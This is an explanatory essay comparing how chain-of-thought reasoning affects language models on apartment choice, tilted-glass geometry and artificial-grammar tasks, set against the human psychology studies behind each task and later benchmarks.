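Liu and colleagues set the difficulty by the average gap per feature between the best apartment and the runner-up. On a scale from −5 to 5, a gap of 0.3 per feature adds up to 0.3 × 80 = 24 points over 80 features. The three difficulty bands are therefore total leads of 8 to 24 points (gaps of 0.1 to 0.3), 24 to 40 points (0.3 to 0.5) and 40 to 80 points (0.5 to 1).

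Each band had 100 questions, and guessing would score 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first with direct answering and then with chain-of-thought.

| Model | Lead of 8–24 points | Lead of 24–40 points | Lead of 40–80 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 → 62 (+12) | 62 → 72 (+10) | 81 → 95 (+14) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 → 50 (+15) | 57 → 58 (+1) | 72 → 84 (+12) |
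| GPT-4o | 47 → 45 (−2) | 57 → 56 (−1) | 80 → 87 (+7) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42 → 6 (−36) | 44 → 5 (−39) | 43 → 20 (−23) |

Each percentage is based on 100 questions and is uncertain by up to about 10 points in either direction, so the averages over all 300 questions are more reliable. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 64% to 76% and Claude 3 Opus from 55% to 64%. GPT-4o rose only from 61% to 63%, because its score changed little except on the easiest questions, where it improved.

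Llama's average fell from 43% to 10%. Liu and colleagues report that it often failed to return an answer after reasoning, which would explain why it scored so far below the 25% expected from guessing. They do not say why, but length is a likely reason, since working through 320 statements at 20 tokens each would take 6,400 of the 8,000 tokens allowed. Writing out the reasoning did lower Llama's score, but this has little in common with the harm Dijksterhuis described, in which people do reach a decision but choose badly.

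### Addition with and without paper

According to the prompt, the models would receive the statements together with "how much the tenant likes or dislikes" each quality. A model with those values only has to add them up, without judging how bad a noisy street is compared with a small kitchen. Liu and colleagues saw the models do this in the chains-of-thought. Sprague and colleagues found the largest gains from chain-of-thought on tasks of this kind, so an improvement here is no surprise.

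A chain-of-thought serves as working memory here by holding a running total, just as it holds the intermediate results for 24 × 36. If the first three scores are 4, −2 and 3, a model can write 4, then 2, then 5. At each step it needs only the last total and the next score, however long the list is. A person adding up a column of figures on paper does the same thing.

Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the context window, which keeps every statement available, whereas people quickly forget most of them. This explains why a model that deliberates need not rely on a handful of features. It cannot by itself explain why chain-of-thought improved the scores, since the models that answered directly also had all 320 statements in view. But those models had nowhere to write down partial totals. They still found the best apartment about 80% of the time in the easiest band, except for Llama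 and, by a small margin, Claude 3 Opus, which scored a little lower. So even without writing, a model can form a rough overall impression from a long list, and writing out the sum makes that impression more precise.

The sums evidently contained errors, because a model that added all the scores correctly would have been right every time in all three bands. Small errors are less likely to change the answer when the lead is large. Misreading a score of 5 as −5 shifts a total by 10 points, so two such mistakes in the runner-up's favour would not overturn a lead of 24 points, but one would overturn a lead of 8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results fit this pattern, with 95% correct on the largest leads and 62% on the smallest.

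The scoring also makes the choice simpler than a real one. Adding the scores assumes that each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are, but Liu and colleagues point out that living near a grocery store is worth more to a tenant who has a kitchen. They also acknowledge that the set-up gives models an advantage, because people, unlike models, cannot go back to a statement once it has disappeared. They considered hiding some of the statements to imitate forgetting, but decided against it because nobody knows whether that would resemble human forgetting. In early trials they told the model it had three minutes to think, or asked it to think very carefully, and neither changed the results. A verbal version of the digit task, meant to distract the model, produced results too noisy to use.

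Several psychologists have instead given people something to consult. In *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009) showed students 48 statements about four cars and let one group take notes. Of the students who deliberated with notes, 70.7% chose the best car, compared with 48.6% of those who deliberated from memory, 52.5% of those who chose immediately and 56.8% of those who solved anagrams before choosing. Only the difference between the two deliberating groups was statistically significant, and barely so (p = .047).

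Other results make it less clear that memory limits people. Thorsteinson and Withrow describe an experiment by Newell and colleagues in which people deliberated either from memory or with a board showing every feature of every apartment. The two groups did about equally well, with 82.6% of those working from memory and 78.3% of those with the board choosing the best apartment. In another experiment, by Rey and colleagues, only half of the people who deliberated with all 48 statements on a sheet of paper chose the best car, compared with 80% of those who answered at once, though the differences between the groups were not significant. Taking notes may help because it makes people select and organise the information as it arrives, which a printed sheet does not require.

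Writing did not harm people's judgments either. In another experiment, Thorsteinson and Withrow had some students spend four minutes listing what they liked and disliked about each of four apartments, which is closer to a chain-of-thought than silent deliberation is. These students' ratings were about the same as those of students who thought silently, solved a distracting task or answered at once.

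Researchers who still think distraction can help have moved towards explanations that involve memory. Abadie and Waroquier (2020) suggest that the studies in which deliberation worked better had features that helped people remember the exact statements. FABBS's *Think, Blink, or Sleep on It* (2019), a summary of an earlier review by the same two psychologists, says that deliberation works better when people can easily get at the information and compare definite qualities, such as a car's mileage or legroom, while distraction works better when they need an overall impression. A model with 320 scored statements in its context window is in the first situation, so even this version of the theory predicts that reasoning should help it.

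The apartment task is therefore a poor example of a human weakness that models do not share. The weakness is doubtful, and where it has appeared, people who deliberated chose worse than people who were distracted, a condition the models were not tested in. If deliberation has little effect on people's choices, then people and models differ only in how much they gain from it, and much of that difference comes from the tests. The students had to weigh the features from memory, whereas the models had the values in front of them and room to add them up. A fair comparison would give people the scores, a pencil and enough time, and most would probably do very well.

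### When the list gets much longer

The 320 statements probably take up a few thousand tokens, a small part of what current models can read. Tests with much longer lists show that models can fail to use information even when all of it fits in the context window. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) gave models long collections of short texts and asked questions such as how many belonged to a certain category. Although each text was easy to classify and slightly wrong counts earned partial credit, most models scored below 50% when the collection reached 128,000 tokens.

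To locate the difficulty, Bertsch and colleagues added the correct category to every text, much as the apartment prompt supplied the tenant's preferences. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, depending on the model. The hard part was finding and combining the relevant items, and the models had little trouble judging each one. Combining information is harder than finding single facts in other tests too. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Qwen3-235B correctly answered 92.3% of questions about a single document at 128,000 tokens, but only 75.5% of those that required counting or comparing across documents.

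More reasoning helps mainly when such lists are short. Bertsch and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano, a small reasoning model, did better on short collections with a high reasoning setting than with a low one, but the difference was small beyond 64,000 tokens. They suggest that the model has room to write down a category for every item and count them only when the list is short. Some models tried to do this on long lists anyway. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56% of the chains-of-thought sampled, and three quarters of these broke off mid-sentence. On 45% of the questions at 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its token allowance before answering. Llama's failure on the apartments looks like a much milder case of the same problem, since its list was far shorter.

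Newer models still have this difficulty, but only with longer texts. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 starts to lose accuracy on the Oolong questions once the text exceeds about 40,000 tokens. For questions that need interpretation more than counting, the effect of chain-of-thought depends on the model. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of understanding long online discussions, chain-of-thought raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.7 from 60.0 to 66.7 and lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B from 42.0 to 39.9.

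Keeping the tally outside the model's text works better than asking the model to read everything and answer. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), GPT-5 scored 59% on a set of Oolong questions with the whole document in its context window, while a coding agent, which can write and run programs to process the document, scored 72%. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds a compact counter that tracks how many different items a model has read. On 174 questions that depended on such counts, accuracy was higher with the counter than with reasoning over the full text, by 63 points for a Qwen model and 56 for a Gemma model.

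## Judging when water in a tilted glass reaches the rim

The apartment problem becomes easy for anyone who can write down the scores and add them, but most people would not know what to write down for the next problem. Two glasses are equally tall and hold water to the same level, but one is wider. If someone tips both at the same rate, does the water reach the two rims at the same angle, or does one glass spill first?

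The narrow glass has to tilt farther than the wide one before the water reaches the rim. The psychologists Daniel Schwartz and John Black (1999) found that people usually got this wrong when simply asked. They did far better when they closed their eyes and tilted an empty or imaginary glass until the water they pictured in it would just reach the rim. In the review *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation*, Hegarty (2004) describes the people who tilted a glass as "almost always correct". Their tilts were not systematically related to the answers they gave when simply asked.

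### What people learn from tilting an imaginary glass

Psychologists call this mental simulation, which means finding out what would happen by imagining it. Schwartz (1997), in *Representational Permeability and Physical Imagery*, explains it in two phases. A person first sets up the scene, including how fast one thing changes with another, such as how fast the water nears the rim as the glass turns. They then imagine the glass turning, and the imagined water moves in response. The person finds the angle by imagining this movement, so they do not have to know it beforehand or be able to say why it is right.

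Some of Schwartz's results suggest that people tilting a glass used knowledge that was missing from their spoken answers. They tilted a glass farther when they imagined molasses in it than when they imagined water, but afterwards said both glasses should tilt by the same amount. They also needed gravity to match the scene they imagined. Those who held a glass sideways and imagined it upright tilted it very inaccurately. A weight in the bottom of the glass made people stop tilting too soon, apparently because the growing pull on their hands made the water seem to rise faster.

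Picturing the glass does not fully explain the skill. Hegarty describes an experiment in which people opened their eyes after tilting the glass and could then adjust the angle. Almost all of them adjusted it, which they would have had no reason to do if their mental picture had been accurate.

Schwartz also varied the order of the two tasks. People who tilted the glasses first did so correctly but then answered the question wrong. People who answered the question first got both wrong. In Schwartz's account, they imagined the water moving to fit their belief about the outcome, instead of basing the outcome on the movement. This order effect is better evidence that words harm performance than the original comparison, in which the people who answered outright may not have known the answer.

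For some mechanical problems, reasoning in words works at least as well as imagining the motion. Schwartz and Black asked people how a row of interlocking gears would turn. People first imagined each gear moving, then noticed that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, and used that rule from then on. Schwartz and Black proposed that people imagine the motion when they have no rule or only an inadequate one. If so, people may do badly when they reason about the tilted glasses in words mainly because few know a rule that works.

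### The geometry of a tilted glass

Aronowitz and Lombrozo (2020) show in *Learning Through Simulation* that a short argument can replace the simulation. Suppose the wide glass is as wide as it is tall, and half full. At a tilt of 45 degrees, the diagonal from a top corner to the opposite bottom corner is level. This diagonal divides the glass in half, so the water's surface runs along it and the water is about to spill. A narrower glass has a steeper diagonal and must tilt farther before that diagonal is level.

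The same reasoning works for other water levels. Take a rectangular glass, seen from the side, with width w, height H and water up to level h. Tilt it by an angle θ until the water touches the rim. If the glass is at least half full, the empty part is now a right-angled triangle. One side runs across the mouth of the glass and has length w. The other runs down the wall and has length w tan θ. Before the tilt, the empty part was a rectangle of width w and height H − h. No water has left the glass, so the two areas are equal:

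½ w² tan θ = w(H − h), which gives tan θ = 2(H − h)/w for h of at least H/2.

In a glass less than half full, the water forms the triangle. Its sides are H, along the lower wall, and H/tan θ, along the bottom. Its area must equal the original area of water, wh, so

½ H²/tan θ = wh, which gives tan θ = H²/(2wh) for h below H/2.

In both formulas a smaller w gives a larger angle, which is the answer that people usually miss.

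For a glass with w = 4, H = 6 and h = 4, tan θ = 2 × 2/4 = 1, so the water reaches the rim at 45 degrees. A glass half as wide, with the same height and water level, has tan θ = 2 and must tilt to about 63 degrees. For a glass with w = 2 and H = 5 to spill at 45 degrees also, 2(5 − h)/2 must equal 1, so h = 4.

The two water levels match here only because the second glass is shorter as well as narrower. Filling both glasses to two thirds of their height would instead put the second level at 3.3, and that glass would not spill until tilted about 59 degrees. If both glasses are at least half full, a correct rule that needs no trigonometry is that the gap between water and rim must be the same fraction of the width in each. In the example, the gaps are 2 out of 4 and 1 out of 2.

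The formulas apply when the liquid's surface stays level, as water's does in a slow tilt. The surface of molasses lags behind the tilt, and people who mentally simulate it seem to allow for that. For water, the whole calculation fits into a few lines of text, so a model given the lengths could solve the problem with a chain-of-thought, without imagining a glass.

### One hundred drawings of glasses

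Liu and colleagues gave models a version of the task with two rectangles, one representing a glass of water and the other an empty glass. The model had to say how high to fill the empty glass so that both would pour at the same angle. The human participants had drawn a line on the glass, which the models could not do, so the empty glass had four marks labelled A to D. The original study used nine combinations of glasses, and Liu and colleagues varied the widths, heights and water levels to make 100 drawings.

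Guessing at random would score 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the five multimodal models.

| Model | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38 | 40 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42 | 38 | −4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 42 | 38 | −4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 36 | +1 |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 39 | 31 | −8 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. Liu and colleagues report p-values from 0.28 to 0.99, although one looks odd. InternVL2's 8-point fall, from 39% to 31%, has a p-value of 0.67, while the 4-point falls of the two Claude models have p-values of 0.28. On the same number of questions, a larger fall should normally give a smaller p-value. A simple comparison of InternVL2's two scores gives about 0.24, which is still far from significant.

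With only 100 drawings, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The ten scores average about 38%. For two scores near that level, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.38 × 0.62/100) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 points,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 13 points either way. GPT-4o's result is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 15. A loss as large as Gemini's on the contradictions would be invisible here. Both conditions used the same drawings, so comparing the answers one by one could narrow the range, but the total scores do not allow that.

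The way Liu and colleagues made the wrong options creates another difficulty. They added random noise to the correct height three times, so the wrong markings could fall above or below the right one. If each wrong marking is equally likely to be too high or too low, the right one is second from the top in three cases out of eight. A model that ignored the water and always chose the second marking from the top would then score about 37.5%, though the limits on where markings could go would shift this figure somewhat. The models' scores lie on either side of that figure, so even the best score is weak evidence that a model worked anything out.

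People did worse when they answered in words than when they simulated the tilt. Nothing suggests that a model answering directly simulates a glass, so both model conditions, direct answering and chain-of-thought, may resemble the one in which people simply answered the question. Chain-of-thought had no successful method to disrupt, and the scores had little room to fall. The results therefore don't show that the models escaped the human problem or that reasoning helped them.

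### Why a model might choose the wrong marking

Liu and colleagues think the models lacked the human advantage because they have no motor experience of handling a glass. This plausibly explains why direct answers were poor. It does not explain why chain-of-thought failed to help, because the geometry requires no such experience. A model may also have misread the lengths in the drawing, or failed to find the formula.

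Small changes to the test would help separate these explanations. If a model did much better when the prompt gave the lengths, it must have had trouble reading the drawing. If it improved only when the prompt also gave the formula, it must have been unable to work out the geometry. If it then solved the problem reliably, it did not need motor experience, at least when it had room to calculate. Liu and colleagues report none of these variants, but later tests offer indirect evidence on each point.

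Models can solve much harder mechanics problems than the tilted glass when they get the measurements in text. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of mechanical systems, such as a Newton's cradle with the mass, size and position of every ball. The model had to write a program that simulated the system, and another program compared the result with an expert's version. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 91.4% of 1,000 tasks involving rigid bodies. It didn't need to imagine the balls swinging because the program it wrote calculated their motion.

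Reasoning before answering raised the success rates of three open models on these tasks by 5 to 9 points (Gemma 4 26B went from 66.0% to 75.0%) and lowered those of two Qwen models by about 4 points. Across the five models, the average number of errors in the positions that determine how parts move fell from about 42 to 13, and the average number in mass and inertia fell from 41 to 10. Gerstmayr and colleagues also allowed more randomness in the choice of tokens when reasoning was on, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of reasoning.

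In *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 3.3 points higher overall with extended reasoning, but 26.7 points lower on questions that invite a naive physics error. There were only five such questions, so the drop is based on very few answers. Tang describes ten runs of each question but also reports 300 answers per model to 100 questions, which would be three runs. If there were three runs, the drop amounts to four answers out of 15.

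### Reasoning about what is in a picture

Models have much more trouble with spatial questions that depend on images. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 37 models *MMR-Life*, a test of five-option questions based on photographs and video frames from everyday life. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the spatial questions, at 25.1%, while people scored about 80% on a smaller sample. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Longer reasoning improved scores on some kinds of question, such as those about analogies, but not on all.

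Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues' *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared answers given with and without chain-of-thought on 13 spatial benchmarks. Chain-of-thought lowered accuracy by an average of about 3% across several families of models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.7% without it and 59.7% with it. Seven of eight reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored below 62.7%, even though their developers had trained them to reason about images. Chain-of-thought raised or lowered the scores of five GPT models by at most 1.2 points. The GPT-5 models are reasoning models, so they may have reasoned even when the prompt did not ask them to.

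Kancheti and colleagues then replaced every image with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76% of the time when answering directly, but 43% of the time with chain-of-thought. ViGoRL, one of the reasoning models, was asked where a cave was relative to some trees. It described a cave entrance at the bottom of the blank image, gave coordinates for it, and concluded that the cave was below the trees. Caves are usually below trees, so the chain-of-thought presented general knowledge as something seen in the image.

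Reasoning seems to help more when a question requires combining several views, though not reliably. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), which tests spatial understanding of video, reasoning raised the scores of nine models by an average of 3.9 points on questions that combined frames, and lowered them by 1.0 on questions about the current view. *VIEW2SPACE* (2026), which tests models on several camera views of a scene, found no consistent benefit from reasoning. The models often wrote long, repetitive reasoning that made little use of the different views.

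*Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of such repetition. A model was asked which of four containers a falling liquid would enter. It correctly listed the containers as grey, green, cyan and pink, but kept writing that the liquid flowed into a blue one. Several times it wrote that there was no blue container, switched to grey or green, and then returned to blue. Writing more gave it no better information about where the liquid was going.

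### When the written answer replaces the image

The image stays in the context window while a model reasons, so the model could in principle use it to correct a false statement. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, examined why this often doesn't happen. On a set of 2,850 spatial questions, short chains of thought significantly lowered the accuracy of six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Part of the loss came from drawings in which the nearer shape was always the larger one. Without those drawings, three models lost accuracy and one gained. Irrelevant text of the same length had little effect as long as it ended before the answer began, and showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. The loss therefore came mainly from the content of the models' reasoning.

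To test this, Zhang made pairs of pictures that differed only in which of two overlapping shapes was in front. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, swapping one picture for the other changed how often it gave the original answer by 62 points. Zhang then kept the model's written reasoning about the first picture, removed the concluding sentence, and showed the model the second picture. The swap now changed the rate by only 8 points. In a similar test with photographs and their mirror images, the average effect across seven models fell from 70 points to 3. In 125 cases the model had written a false statement about the original photograph, and the image never led it to the right answer.

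This resembles what happened to Schwartz's participants when they answered the question before tilting the glasses. In both cases, a verbal conclusion overrode information that was still available and that had worked well on its own. Some of that information was still present inside the models. Zhang trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three of the models as they stated which shape was in front, and it identified the true order with 88% to 93% accuracy. The resemblance does not show that the same process is at work in people, who had trouble with a movement they imagined rather than a picture in front of them.

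When answering directly, many of the models used a shortcut, treating whichever shape was lower in the picture as closer. Writing weakened this tendency in all 13 open models that Zhang tested for it, which helped some that had relied on it heavily. But writing also led models to misread the overlap between shapes, which is the cue that actually shows which one is in front. Chain-of-thought therefore tended to help or harm depending on whether the relation a model wrote down was more or less accurate than its direct answer. A similar problem could arise with the drawings of glasses, because a model that wrongly writes that a glass is half full will carry that error into the formula.

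The six leading closed models in Zhang's study did not lose accuracy when they reasoned. Zhang also tested whether they would follow a new image that contradicted their correct description of the old one. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new image. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, which Zhang ran with reasoning switched off, followed their earlier descriptions, as the open models had. Claude and GPT reasoned again before their final answers, which may have given them a chance to check the image. Training can also encourage models to use the image. In a pilot with one open model, Zhang kept the written reasoning fixed during training while the correct answer depended on the image, and the model learned to use the image again on natural photographs.

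## Learning the hidden rules of an artificial grammar

Chain-of-thought clearly lowered scores when Liu and colleagues tested models on strings of letters, though it had made no measurable difference with the drawings of glasses. Each model saw 15 strings that followed the same hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. Psychologists have used this task since the 1960s to study what people can learn without being able to say what they have learned.

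The rules form a finite-state grammar, which is like a map of one-way paths. To make a string, a person begins at the start, writes down the letter on each path they take, and stops at the exit. The map below has four points between the start and the exit.

| Point | Letters that can come next, and where they lead |
|---|---|
| Start | F to point 1, D to point 2 |
| 1 | D to point 3 |
| 2 | Z back to point 2, G to point 4 |
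| 3 | Q back to point 3, X to point 1, M to point 4, C to the exit |
| 4 | Q back to point 4, B to point 1, U to point 3, R to the exit |

The string DGBDC, for example, goes from the start through points 2, 4, 1 and 3 to the exit. DGBMC breaks the rules because only D can follow B. Loops allow longer strings, such as DZZGR, which takes the Z path twice.

### What people learn from the strings

Arthur Reber introduced the method in 1967. As the review chapter *Implicit Learning* describes it, participants first study a set of strings. The experimenter doesn't mention a grammar and words the instructions to discourage analysis. After the study phase, the experimenter tells participants that the strings followed rules and asks them to sort new strings by whether they follow the same rules. Participants usually do better than chance, but cannot state the rules.

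People may unconsciously absorb the grammar itself, but a simpler explanation is that they remember which letters go together. Someone who has noticed that D always follows B, for example, can reject DGBMC without knowing the map. Perruchet and Pacteau (1991), in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*, argue that knowing fragments of two or three letters is enough to explain how people do on the standard tests. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, likewise found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings could account for their success with whole ones.

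Liu and colleagues' explanation is that words capture such patterns poorly. That is plausible for the map as a whole, but a fragment such as "D follows B" is easy to put into words. If people rely on such fragments, talking may do harm for a different reason. For example, it may lead them to look for a broader rule and settle on a wrong one.

*Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artificial Grammar Tasks* (Fallshore and Schooler, 1993) reports the human result behind the model test. Describing a face harms memory of it, and Fallshore and Schooler wanted to know whether the same happens with things people have learned but can't explain. People who described what they knew after studying the strings did worse than people who did not.

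Results are less consistent when experimenters tell people to look for rules. Reber reported in 1976 that this instruction made people do worse, but not all studies have found this. Liu and colleagues drew on a paper by van den Bos and Poletiek whose title is a question about when deliberate learning of a grammar works. Telling people to look for rules changes how they study the strings, whereas Fallshore and Schooler's participants received their instructions after studying them. A model using chain-of-thought looks for rules and states them at the same time, while all the examples are still in its context window.

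### The same task with 100 grammars

Liu and colleagues generated 100 random grammars similar in layout to the one used in the human studies. For each grammar, the model saw 15 strings and then judged, one at a time, whether 44 others followed the grammar. Half of them did, and the other half were valid strings with one letter changed. Guessing would score 50% on the resulting 4,400 questions.

Unlike the human participants, the models were told from the start that the strings followed rules. This probably made little difference, because a pilot version that asked the models to memorise the strings gave very similar results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

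| Model | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | −23.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | −6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 | −8.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 58.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 | −2.0 |

Four models lost 6 points or more, far more than the difference of about 2 points that chance could produce with this many questions. The losses of the other three Llama models were small, so they are less certain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not lose accuracy, though both of its scores were below Claude 3 Opus's score with direct answers.

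GPT-4o's accuracy fell the most with chain-of-thought, but it also had the highest accuracy when answering directly. The eight models scored between 53.5% and 87.5% with direct answers, and between 51.5% and 67.7% with chain-of-thought. Whatever allowed GPT-4o to do so well when it answered directly mostly stopped working when it reasoned first.

The reasoning model o1-preview answered only 440 of the questions. It scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same questions when it answered directly. This 36.3-point gap is the largest that Liu and colleagues report for this task, but it compares two different models, and o1-preview might be worse at the task. In another test on a subset of 440 questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.0% with direct answers to 62.5% with chain-of-thought. If these were the same questions, as the matching 94.0% scores suggest, most of the gap also appears when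 GPT-4o is compared with itself, and o1-preview scored only about 5 points lower than GPT-4o with chain-of-thought.

### A rule that the examples contradict

Liu and colleagues published one of GPT-4o's failures in full. The question was whether DGBDQC follows the same rules as these 15 strings:

| Length | Strings |
|---|---|
| Seven letters | FDMQUQC, FDQMUMR, DZGBDMR, DGUMQQR, DGUMUMR, FDMUXDC |
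| Six letters | DGUMQR, FDQXDC, FDMQQR, DGQQUC, FDMUMR |
| Five letters | FDXDC, DGBDC, DGQQR, DZZGR |

The map at the start of this section generates all 15 strings and has the layout that Liu and colleagues used, so it is very probably the grammar the question is based on. It also generates DGBDQC by following the same route as DGBDC and going once around the Q loop at point 3, so the correct answer is yes.

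GPT-4o began its chain-of-thought by writing that all the strings have seven letters, although only six of them do. It then listed the letters it had seen in each position, judged every letter of DGBDQC acceptable, and rejected the string for being one letter short. The list also had mistakes, such as leaving out B as a possible third letter, yet a few lines later GPT-4o wrote that the B in third place was valid. This contradiction is a reason to be careful about treating a chain-of-thought as a record of how the model decided.

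Comparing neighbouring letters would have given the right answer. Every pair of neighbouring letters in DGBDQC occurs in the examples: DG, GB and BD in DGBDC, DQ in FDQXDC, and QC at the end of FDMQUQC.

Checking letter pairs would also have caught nearly all the wrong versions of this string. Suppose a model accepts any string that starts with F or D, ends in C or R, and contains only pairs that occur in the examples. The grammar uses 11 letters, so there are 60 ways to replace one letter of DGBDQC with another, all of which break the rules. The letter-pair method rejects 59 of them. It wrongly accepts only DGBDQR, because QR occurs in the examples but R cannot come next at point 3. The method would seldom reject a valid string, since the examples contain 28 of the 30 pairs that the map allows. GPT-4o's direct answers may have depended on something like this, though its scores alone can't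 show that.

### Simpler grammars, more reasoning and a hint

Changing the amount of randomness in GPT-4o's word choice made almost no difference to the loss of accuracy from chain-of-thought. Liu and colleagues then simplified the grammars by merging points. With five points, counting the start and the exit, accuracy was 88.6% for direct answering and 76.6% for chain-of-thought. With four points, it was 83.7% and 66.5%. The loss disappeared only with three points, because every answer was correct with both methods.

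They also tried tree-of-thought, in which a model writes several lines of reasoning and then chooses between them. GPT-4o wrote five lines of reasoning for each question and voted five times on which was best. It scored 64.5% on the 440 questions, hardly better than its 62.5% with a single chain-of-thought and far below 94.0%.

Finally, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for letter pairs and use them, and it scored 68.4%. They compared this with its scores on all 4,400 questions, which were 64.4% with ordinary chain-of-thought and 87.5% with direct answers. But they tested the hint only on the 440 questions that o1-preview had answered, where GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers. The gap between the hint and direct answers was therefore about 26 points, rather than the 19 their comparison suggests. The hint probably improved on ordinary chain-of-thought by about 6 points, which is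 close to what chance could produce with so few questions.

So looking for the wrong kind of pattern was only part of GPT-4o's problem. To use letter pairs in writing, a model has to split up 15 strings correctly and check each pair against them, but it does not read text letter by letter. In *SyntaxBench*, a token of random text contained 1.9 characters on average. This may make it harder to count or separate letters and might help explain the seven-letter mistake, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

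### Finding the hidden rules of a game

Participants in Reber's task never have to state the grammar. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added hidden rules to chess, Texas Hold'em poker, dice and blackjack, showed models records of play, and asked them to work out and state the rules. In chess, for instance, a piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o judged three times whether a model's rule matched the real one, and the majority judgement was used.

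Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On the hidden rules, the four reasoning models did worse than the four models without built-in reasoning. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 identified one hidden chess rule 55–65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts did so less than 25% of the time. In one poker example, a hand of five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind. GPT-4o's answer mentioned a possible pattern involving primes, while OpenAI's o3 ran for more than two and a half minutes and answered that the hand with more distinct cards wins.

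These results compare different models, such as o1-preview and GPT-4o, and some pairs were badly matched. For example, the version of DeepSeek-R1 in the study was far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o was also both one of the models tested and the judge. The results described below, for models that reasoned in a different way, are better evidence that the reasoning itself was at fault.

Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how errors enter a chain-of-thought. They treat the model's current belief as a point that should move towards the right answer with each step. If eₖ is the distance from the right answer after step k, their account amounts to

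eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ + γₖεₖ.

Here α, between −1 and 1, measures how well the step addresses what is still wrong, ε is the random error in carrying out the step, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how far the model shifts its belief in response. If γ is 0.5, α is 1 and there is no random error, an error of 8 shrinks to 4 and then to 2. If the model pursues a misleading question, so that α is −0.5, the same error of 8 grows to 10 and then to 12.5. The seven-letter rule would be a misleading step of this kind.

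Jin and colleagues also argue that there is a best number of steps, after which further reasoning makes the answer worse. This doesn't follow from the equation alone. If α, γ and the typical size of ε are the same at every step, the expected squared error moves in only one direction, so a turning point requires later steps to be worse than earlier ones. In each game, stopping too early or too late accounted for less than 8% of the failures they examined.

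Mistakes in carrying out the steps were much more common. The largest group, 40–61% of failures depending on the model and game, involved unsuitable arithmetic, such as treating card suits as numbers. In other cases the models made up rules with no support in the examples, or generalised from too few of them. Generalising from too few examples also causes problems when a rule has exceptions.

Different instructions greatly reduced the problem. Jin and colleagues gave the reasoning models a template for proposing rules and checking them, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Together, these changes raised accuracy on several hidden rules in chess and dice by 20–40%. The reasoning models then did better than the models without reasoning in most of the games. A model can therefore find hidden rules through written reasoning when it proposes sensible rules and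 checks them. GPT-4o failed to do this with the seven-letter rule.

### Right answers from wrong rules

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, compared direct answering with chain-of-thought in the same models. They gave 16 models 8,594 problems from nine collections. In each problem, the model saw a few inputs with their outputs and had to produce the output for a new input. Some problems changed grids of symbols according to a rule, and others translated sentences into an invented language or transformed lists of numbers. Direct answering beat chain-of-thought by an average of 5.1 points. Tree-of-thought scored 9.6 points below direct answering.

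In the two collections where Zheng and colleagues could vary the number of examples, the gap grew as that number rose from 3 to 15. The extra examples evidently helped direct answers more, although they should also have made a written rule easier to check.

Part of the harm came from putting text between the examples and the answer. Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, and accuracy generally fell as this filler grew longer. When they moved a model's own reasoning before the examples, accuracy recovered substantially but remained below that of direct answering. On two of the collections, models did better after filler than after reasoning about the problem, so the content of the reasoning also does harm. In Zhang's spatial tests, by contrast, irrelevant text did little damage.

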